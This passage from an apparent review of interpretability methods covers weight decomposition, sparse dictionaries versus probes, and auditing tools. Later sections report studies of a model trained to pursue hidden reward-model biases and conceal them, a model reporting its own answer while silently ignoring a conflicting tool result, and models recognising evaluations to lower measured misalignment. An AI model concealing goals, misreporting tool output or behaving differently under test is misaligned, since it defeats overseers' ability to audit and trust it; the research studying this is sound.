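Attribution graphs also don't explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens. A head compares tokens to determine which earlier ones to attend to, and it copies information from them. The graphs include the copying but treat the attention pattern as fixed.

For some prompts, the graph omits the main part of the computation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", many models complete it with an induction head, which attends to the token that followed the current word earlier in the text. Haiku's graph runs directly from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" and doesn't show that the word "Aunt" made the head attend there. Researchers had explained this behaviour in small models years earlier without dictionaries, so Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a kind of regression.

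In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" to latents on the token "B", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these latents affect the output. The researchers could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

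Latents can in principle describe attention too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates the induction head in these terms. An earlier head gives each token a feature for "the previous word was X", and the induction head matches this with the feature for X at the current token. Attention is hard to describe this way because each attention score depends on pairs of latents, one from each token. If 100 latents are active at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head, and the model has many heads and many pairs of tokens. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining attention patterns through such pairs and adding them to attribution graphs.

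A researcher who examines the pairs for one head at a time could also miss what several heads do together. In the line-break task, several heads each supplied part of the comparison between the current count and the line width, and only their sum was precise. A standard transcoder can't replace the whole attention layer, because it predicts a token's output from that token's input alone, while an attention layer's output also depends on other tokens.

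Bushnaq and colleagues found the same kind of spread in a four-layer language model. They split the attention weights themselves into parts, and the parts typically spanned several heads, including those that attend to the previous token. They say this may be the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve multiple heads.

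## Does decomposing the weights instead avoid these limits?

Bushnaq and colleagues found the attention parts spread over several heads by using parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations. Unlike a transcoder, which replaces a layer with a newly trained one, parameter decomposition keeps the original layer and rewrites its weights as a sum of parts, so its descriptions always use the network's own architecture. The method assumes that a network uses only some of these parts on any one input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be in several layers, but removing them should not affect the network's output on text about something else.

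### How to split a weight matrix

The simplest possible part is a rank-one matrix, written uvᵀ. It takes the dot product of its input with a direction v and outputs that multiple of another direction u, so it reads one direction and writes one. A weight matrix W then becomes

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that training tries to shrink. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

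A second network, trained alongside the parts, uses the activations to assign each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. To test these values, researchers multiply each part by any number m between g and 1, then run the original network with the altered matrix. A part with importance 1 is therefore left unchanged, while a part with importance 0 can be kept, removed, or scaled to any strength in between. The remainder is always given importance 0. The network's final output should hardly change, whichever values of m they choose. Training also penalises the total importance, so that as few parts as possible are treated as necessary.

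The free choice of combinations penalises splitting. Suppose a "matrix" is just the number 2, which doubles its input, and a decomposition splits it into one doubling part for French text and another for computer code. The two parts add up to 4, so the remainder has to be −2. On French text with an input of 1, the correct output is 2.

| What is switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| French part | 2 |
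| French part, code part at half strength | 3 |
| French part, code part | 4 |
| French part, code part, remainder | 2 |

The split fails in the second and third rows. It could pass if each part multiplied by 1 instead of 2, but then every input would need both parts, when a single doubling part is enough. This test doesn't apply to transcoders, because a latent that doesn't fire contributes nothing by definition.

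### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each part was a full set of weights for the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times as much memory as the network itself. For each input, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output, and trained the few highest-scoring parts to reproduce that output on their own. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks: one that stored features in superposition, one that computed more functions than it had neurons, and one that spread such functions over several layers.

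Stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced later in 2025, replaced the full-size parts with rank-one matrices and the gradient estimates with a trained importance function. It tested removals by drawing each m at random. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They first decomposed a two-layer model that had learned to copy whichever token followed an earlier marker. Five of the model's six query, key and value matrices each used a single part, and the parts were active where the known two-step circuit requires them.

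Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two parts in the first MLP made the model much less likely to name the right sport in one sentence, with little effect on the other. But with so little text, most parts weren't needed for either sentence, and training could use them to build a smaller circuit that the original model didn't have. They discouraged this by replacing only a random selection of matrices at a time, so that no part could depend on the others being present.

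Removing parts at random tests only typical combinations of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when a decomposition was trained only on random removals, a deliberate search could find permitted removals that left the output worse than random. Their adversarial version, from April 2026, runs such a search during training and adjusts the parts to withstand it.

They also added a penalty against parts that serve two unrelated functions. Splitting such a part in two doesn't reduce the total importance, so the earlier losses didn't reward it. The new penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency with which the network needs a part, so the penalty for one part needed on half of all tokens is larger than the combined penalty for two parts each needed on a quarter.

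An unlimited search would be too strict a test. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each disturb some quantity by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. Together they cancel, but a search that removes only the downward ones leaves a disturbance of 50. A sensible decomposition of a network that uses superposition could easily fail such a test. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same choices across a whole batch of text, so that the choices can't be tailored to coincidences in a single input.

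### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were alive at the end of training. The model needed an average of 205 parts per token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts switched on, and how much of the original training compute would have given the same loss.

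| What is switched on | Prediction loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above ½ | 3.02 | 8% |

With 205 parts per token (the fourth row), this short description predicts text only as well as the model did after 12% of its training. The dictionary for GPT-4 had a similar result, 10%, while replacing just one layer, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

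The decomposition also fails when the search for harmful removals runs longer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing supposedly unneeded parts can make the predictions far worse than that. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a good decomposition should be, but they suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

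The results on splitting are better. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the number in the main run, the number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The 6,500 to 7,000 range isn't directly comparable with the count of about 10,000, because this test defined "alive" differently.

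A second test of splitting is less convincing. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of the parts in the smallest weight decomposition had more than one close match in the largest. But weight parts match poorly even between runs that differ only in their random seed, so few would have two close matches whether or not they had split.

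### Comparison with transcoders

When each method was trained in its usual way, the weight parts raised prediction loss less than transcoders did at equal sparsity, under three ways of counting what is active. This comparison favours the weight parts because they are trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. Some of these transcoders read the original activations at every layer, and others read activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The table shows the rise in loss when all four MLPs are replaced.

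| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Weight parts | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders match or beat the weight parts under the conditions they were trained for but fail badly under the others. This suggests that they learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating each MLP. Weight parts avoid this failure for reasons other than greater accuracy.

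They were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

### Attention, circuits and a hand edit

Attribution graphs usually treat attention patterns as fixed. Decomposing the weights can help explain these patterns, because an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is a matrix times an activation. Splitting both matrices into parts makes the score a sum over pairs of query and key parts, plus terms from the remainders that the parts don't capture. In layer 1, one query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing that query part sharply reduced this attention, while removing any other query part had little effect.

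The removal test also showed that some circuits were too small. The model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 14 parts that makes this prediction when all other parts are off, but it failed completely when they switched other parts back on in ways found by a search for harmful combinations. They then built a larger circuit that withstood the search.

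Removing the outputs of layer-1 attention from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing them from the larger circuit lowered it to 0.021 during an adversarial search, but left it near 1 when everything outside the circuit was off. So a circuit tested in isolation can give the right answer without a step that the network relies on.

For the hand edit, the researchers chose a part that fires on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This took no training data, but it disturbed other predictions. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, with less disturbance both near the emoticons and elsewhere. With only ten examples, fine-tuning was better than the hand edit near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers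 had picked this task because the model has a few parts that deal almost exclusively with emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

### Tying weight parts to activation features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposed combining the two approaches. Its method jointly learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a set of rank-one weight parts, with one latent for each part. Each latent determines when its part is active, and the active parts have to reproduce the weight matrix's output directly. Earlier weight decompositions had to learn from changes in the model's final output, which may be many layers away.

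A transcoder is a special case of this scheme. Each latent's input and output directions together form a rank-one matrix that switches on when the latent fires, so Cao and colleagues argue that transcoders are already a form of parameter decomposition.

They tested one weight matrix in each of three models. For each part tested, they gave a language model four passages on which that part fires and one on which a different part fires, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

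| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts tied to activation features | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for the same matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The adversarial method was at or near chance on both larger models. Poor tuning may partly explain this. Bushnaq and colleagues say that several settings usually need adjusting for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same main loss weights for all three. They did try ignoring weak importance values and controlling sparsity automatically, but neither change fixed the problem on the larger models.

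They also tried changing one activation feature by deleting the weight parts that affect it most. On Qwen3-8B, this was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. Even so, only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen feature.

The new method scales better partly because its parts don't have to add up to the original matrix or be freely removable. Adding the removal test to the transcoder cut its score on Qwen3-8B from 0.60 to 0.22. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is the safeguard against splitting. And if the parts don't add up to the matrix, subtracting one from the weights may add something new instead of removing something that was there.

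### Which limits go away?

Decomposing the weights removes the need for a replacement layer with a different mathematical form, and it makes it possible to study attention patterns. It also suits computations on curves. In the earlier example of numbers on a half-circle, describing the addition of 20 with separate latents took nine rules. The same addition is a single rotation of a plane, which two rank-one parts of the weights can perform.

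Decomposing the weights greatly reduces splitting if researchers keep the removal test, but absorption could survive. For example, a weight matrix might simply copy the earlier parent and child features, whose directions f₁ and f₂ are at right angles. The natural parts are f₁f₁ᵀ and f₂f₂ᵀ, but f₁(f₁ − f₂)ᵀ and (f₁ + f₂)f₂ᵀ have the same sum. When both features are present at strength 1, the first part of this second pair reads 1 − 1 = 0, so removing it changes nothing, and the second part writes both features. This absorbing pair passes every removal test and needs 0.5 parts per input on average, compared with 0.7 for the natural pair. This advantage depends on the features having equal strengths when both are present, because otherwise the network needs both parts.

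Weight decomposition also depends on data, since the importance of a part depends on the text used to judge it. The two tiny networks behaved identically on their dataset, although one counted features and the other checked for exactly one. Their weights differ, so their parts must add up to different matrices. But the weights that distinguish them never affect an output on that dataset, so a decomposition could put those weights in parts it marks as unneeded on every input. The parts it marks as needed would then look the same for both networks.

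Different runs also disagree on the parts. Across seeds, the average cosine between a part's direction and its closest match was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions. Transcoders trained on the final output scored lower, at 0.35 to 0.44, but ordinary ones scored 0.61 to 0.81. One possible reason for the disagreement is that different decompositions can work equally well, as in the rotation example, where any two perpendicular read directions in the plane will do. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition.

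Weight decomposition also does not yet fully explain how parts combine. Each part is linear, but the neurons between matrices are nonlinear, so the effect of one part still depends on which others are active. The attribution graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues built from weight parts show how strongly one part influenced another on a prompt, but not the function that connects them.

Decomposing the weights may take even more computation than training dictionaries. Based on the published dimensions, the network that assigns importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it analyses, and it trained on 13 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model. That ratio may fall for larger models, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest saving computation by decomposing a model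 only for a narrow set of text. No one has yet shown that the full method works on a model of practical size.

Another option is to train networks that are readable from the start. Cao and colleagues cite transformers with sparse weights and MLPs with a simpler kind of nonlinearity. This doesn't help with models that already exist, and the resulting models may be less capable, as happened in many earlier attempts.

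## Do the limits matter for detecting, steering and auditing in practice?

Many uses of sparse dictionaries don't need a complete account of the network. A monitor has to flag harmful requests, a steering method has to change the output as intended, and an auditor has to find out why a model misbehaves. A dictionary with errors and missing latents might still do these tasks well, so researchers have compared dictionaries with simpler methods on them.

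### Detecting harmful intent

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. They counted a prompt as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

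Some researchers expected classifiers built on SAE latents to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every direction in the activation, including ones that separate the training examples only by chance. A classifier limited to a few latents is less likely to rely on such directions, provided that the latents match real concepts.

The 4,046 training examples were built from harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The team added four kinds of jailbreak to harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocuous instructions. The team scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random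 harmless one.

A linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single latent scored lower. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Training data explains part of this gap. Google had trained its original dictionaries for the chat model on web text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. Dictionaries trained on web text can lack a clear latent for refusal, as the earlier comparison on a small Qwen model showed, so Smith and colleagues retrained theirs on real chat exchanges. The best single latent improved a lot and sometimes came close to the linear probe, but didn't match it. Training from scratch worked about as well as continuing to train the old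 dictionary. Adding the probe's prompts to the dictionary's training text made no significant difference.

Reconstruction error seems to explain another part. When the team trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the activation, performance on familiar prompts fell by less than 0.003. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with the retrained one. So the reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed on unfamiliar prompts. The team didn't isolate the effect of absorption, composition or any other fault of individual latents.

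The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. An early version of the training set contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and the team noticed this because one of the best SAE latents responded to question marks. They removed this and similar differences from the data before training either detector. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on new prompts.

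### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

A result on one task may not hold for others, and a probe trained to detect harm from thousands of clean examples leaves little room for improvement. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 113 classification datasets under harder conditions: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

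The researchers compared a toolkit of ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, with one that also included classifiers built on SAE latents. For each dataset, they picked each toolkit's best method on validation data and then scored it on test data. They needed to pick the method before testing because SAE classifiers will win on some of the 113 datasets by luck, and counting those wins afterwards would show an advantage that nobody could have used in advance. Adding SAE classifiers to the toolkit gave no consistent improvement in any of the four conditions.

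According to Smith and colleagues, the exceptions are cases with very corrupted labels and perhaps those with little data. SAE classifiers also did better on simple concepts for which the dictionary had one highly relevant latent.

SAEs may have an advantage in combining information from a whole prompt. In a study of detecting biological misuse, Bricken and others took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt and got slightly better results than with linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method can beat a probe that reads only one token, but doesn't consistently beat one that learns which tokens to attend to. So at least part of the gain came from reading more tokens. In the DeepMind task, taking the maximum helped little, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's turn.

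### Steering and concept detection in AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and others published in 2025, tests both detection and steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its concepts come from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so the dictionary should have a latent for each one. For detection, a method scores passages by how strongly they express a concept. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates whether the answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, each from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

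For detecting whether a concept is present, a simple difference between average activations with and without the concept reached an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for SAE latents. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, while the difference of averages scored 0.24 and SAE latents scored 0.16.

Much of the detection gap arose because the published automatic labels led to the wrong latent, even though the dictionary usually contained one that detected the concept fairly well. When Wu and others used labelled examples to choose the latent instead, AUROC rose to about 0.92, but steering didn't improve.

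A latent that detects a concept need not be good at producing it. Dana Arad and others reported later in 2025 that steering improved two- to threefold when they kept only latents with a clear effect on the output, which made SAEs competitive with some supervised methods. A related note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. AxBench's steering score therefore partly depends on how people chose latents, and a better rule for choosing them narrows the gap. Prompting is still a strong alternative when someone can ask the model for what they want.

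### What do these losses show about the latents?

Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs don't find the concepts needed for an important task, although a linear probe can find a useful direction. They gave two possible explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe would be combining many concepts and the SAE could be working as intended. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the SAE may have failed to learn it.

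Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether latents represent concepts crisply or completely. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. The idea that relying on a few sensible concepts improves generalisation is a claim about interpretability in general, and Marks thought the case for it had been fairly weak from the start.

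A simple example supports him. Suppose harmful prompts activate 20 concepts, a perfect dictionary has one latent for each, and any five latents are enough to classify the training set. If a new jailbreak suppresses the five that a sparse classifier uses, the classifier fails completely, while a probe that weights all 20 equally keeps three-quarters of its signal. The sparse classifier fails because it relies on so few latents, even though the latents themselves are sound.

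A member of the DeepMind team answered that SAEs should still be judged on tasks people care about. Doing somewhat worse than a probe would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concept. The team also changed its mind because of several other failures, including published results on steering and on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and because of known faults such as absorption. The few clear wins seemed to involve niche settings and simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression.

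I think Marks is right that even a perfect dictionary could do worse than a probe, so the result can't show that latents fail to match the model's concepts. But I think the DeepMind team is right that someone who has thousands of labelled examples and wants a monitor should train the probe. The drop in performance on reconstructed activations is better evidence against the dictionary itself, since it doesn't depend on restricting the classifier to a few latents.

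Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people decide which latents a classifier may use based on their understanding of those latents. This test makes use of the latents' labels, which are the only thing a dictionary has that a probe lacks.

### Removing a cue without labelled examples

Marks and colleagues had run such a test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the 2024 study that traced subject–verb agreement. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. On balanced data, the classifier was right only about 62% of the time. They then read the labels of the latents the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to 93% after some retraining, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

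They did this without any examples that separated gender from profession, which an ordinary probe for gender would have needed. Marks regards this as a more important use of interpretability than discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and assigns the latter only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. Some unwanted reasoning may be very hard to isolate with data. For example, a model that tells people what they already believe will often give the same answer as one that tells them what it thinks is true.

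Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it looked, and he is less confident that the method will work on harder ones. But word deletion works only when the cue appears in a short list of words, and a model's motives generally don't. Another reader questioned whether the situation would arise in practice, since people who put a lot of effort into interpretability could use that effort to create the missing data instead.

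### Finding what nobody named in advance

The question-mark latent was a small discovery, because nobody had thought to look for question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a larger problem in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. So many of the official labels were wrong that one latent predicted grammaticality about as accurately as they did. In both cases researchers learned something about the data from the dictionary, and they can use one model's dictionary this way even if they plan to train a different model.

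Some researchers use SAEs mainly to generate hypotheses about data. In HypotheSAEs (2025), Rajiv Movva and others trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as headlines, selected the latents that predicted an outcome such as the number of clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis that people can check on new data. The method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods it was compared with. A description is useful here if it predicts the outcome on texts that weren't used to select the latent, even if the latent isn't a unit of any network's computation.

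Dictionaries have also led to findings about models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which explains the DeepMind team's later change of direction, lists three: models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, they sometimes plan ahead without writing out the plan, and one model had a hidden goal that researchers could extract.

Simpler methods can lead to some of the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used their latents to find problems in datasets, then found similar problems by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary linear probe. This works when the problem affects a classifier someone has already trained. It is less obviously a substitute for latents when the researcher has only a model whose behavior is puzzling and no trained classifier.

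### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The hidden goal came from an auditing exercise that Marks and others published in 2025. They trained a Claude model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. Other researchers, who didn't know the goal, then had to find it.

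SAE latents helped expose the objective, but semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a competitive way to find it in the training documents. Trenton Bricken and others later gave the task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the data used for the altered model but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents, which reflects the known limit that a dictionary depends on its training data. For this task, the dictionary worked partly as a way to search its own training text. Such a dictionary is least likely to have the right latent for an objective that nobody has written down, which is the kind an auditor would most like to find.

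In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an SAE trained only on general text. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model had learned that its odd preferences were documented errors of reward models. SAEs didn't reliably raise the success rate with any combination of tools. Their latents revealed individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them.

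Dictionaries were more useful in a real audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors had rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph showed that latents for "ends with 91" were already active on the original question. The model had computed the answer before the tool ran, and that earlier answer influenced its reply more than the tool's output did. The auditors had already formed this hypothesis using another method, and they used the graph to check it.

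### Natural language autoencoders

That other method was the natural language autoencoder, which replaces the list of latents with a paragraph of text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and generates a description of up to a few hundred words. Another copy, cut off at the layer under study, is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* defines a good description as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for lower squared error, while ordinary training improves the other copy.

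This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of passages, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier style. The summaries alone explained about 30 to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the text probably doesn't carry much hidden code.

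In the auditing exercise, agents with this tool found the root cause even without the model's training data. The comparison with SAEs isn't quite even, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model and so already had the invented documents in its weights. An auditor could also start a verbalizer from a copy of a real model, so this is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that text is a better format than a dictionary in general. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a verbalizer at a later layer included specific biases but never the reward models behind them.

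Unlike a dictionary, the descriptions aren't limited to a fixed set of latents and don't require anyone to work out labels from examples. But they contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but a false claim about what the model is thinking would be much harder to catch.

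The method also takes far more compute than an SAE, which can be run on every token. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the two copies together have roughly 1.7 times the model's parameters, and the verbalizer writes a whole passage for each activation. In tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 privately suspected an evaluation, the researchers therefore sampled 50 tokens per response. They found suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any. But in a test about blackmail, they found less suspicion in the sampled tokens than the model openly expressed, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response.

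### Dictionaries to discover, probes to act?

Nanda and colleagues consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovery without labels, but they think researchers who already have a clear thing to study do better to build a dataset for it. The evidence supports their second claim well. Probes performed best or tied for best in both detection studies, and prompting performed best at steering.

SAEs also did no better than a simpler method in a safety test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda, the direction came from the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts.

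The evidence that dictionaries help with discovery is weaker. Most of it consists of individual successes, which don't show how often a dictionary misses something important, and in several of these cases a simpler method later worked equally well. The audits show that a dictionary may lack a concept because the text it was trained on didn't contain it.

The experiment with professors and nurses doesn't fit the division either. The researchers knew which cue they wanted to remove, but they used latents to target it because they had no data for a probe. It may be better to divide cases by whether suitable labelled data exist. When they do, a probe or a difference of averages is the obvious first choice. Otherwise, a dictionary can suggest where to look or what to change, and another method should check the suggestion.

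### How laboratories have changed their priorities

In March 2025, the DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority. It had come to think that the field's investment made sense only if SAEs could transform interpretability, which now looked unlikely. It didn't call SAEs useless, and it welcomed work on their known faults and on dictionaries that need less compute. In the team's December 2025 essay, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction without learning whether this made models easier to understand. They now start projects from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

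Some readers objected that scientists can rarely predict what a deep discovery will be good for, so short-term tasks may steer people away from the most important work. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. DeepMind gave research on SAEs lower priority but kept building them, and released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted over the past year towards work likely to affect safety now or within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey's reasons for the shift include the need to investigate real incidents, such as unauthorised computer intrusions by AI systems, and the worry that a model's written reasoning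 reveals less as the model does more of its thinking without writing it out. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

These reasons are about what safety work now needs, so the shift doesn't show that Anthropic has given up on dictionaries. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a new version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.
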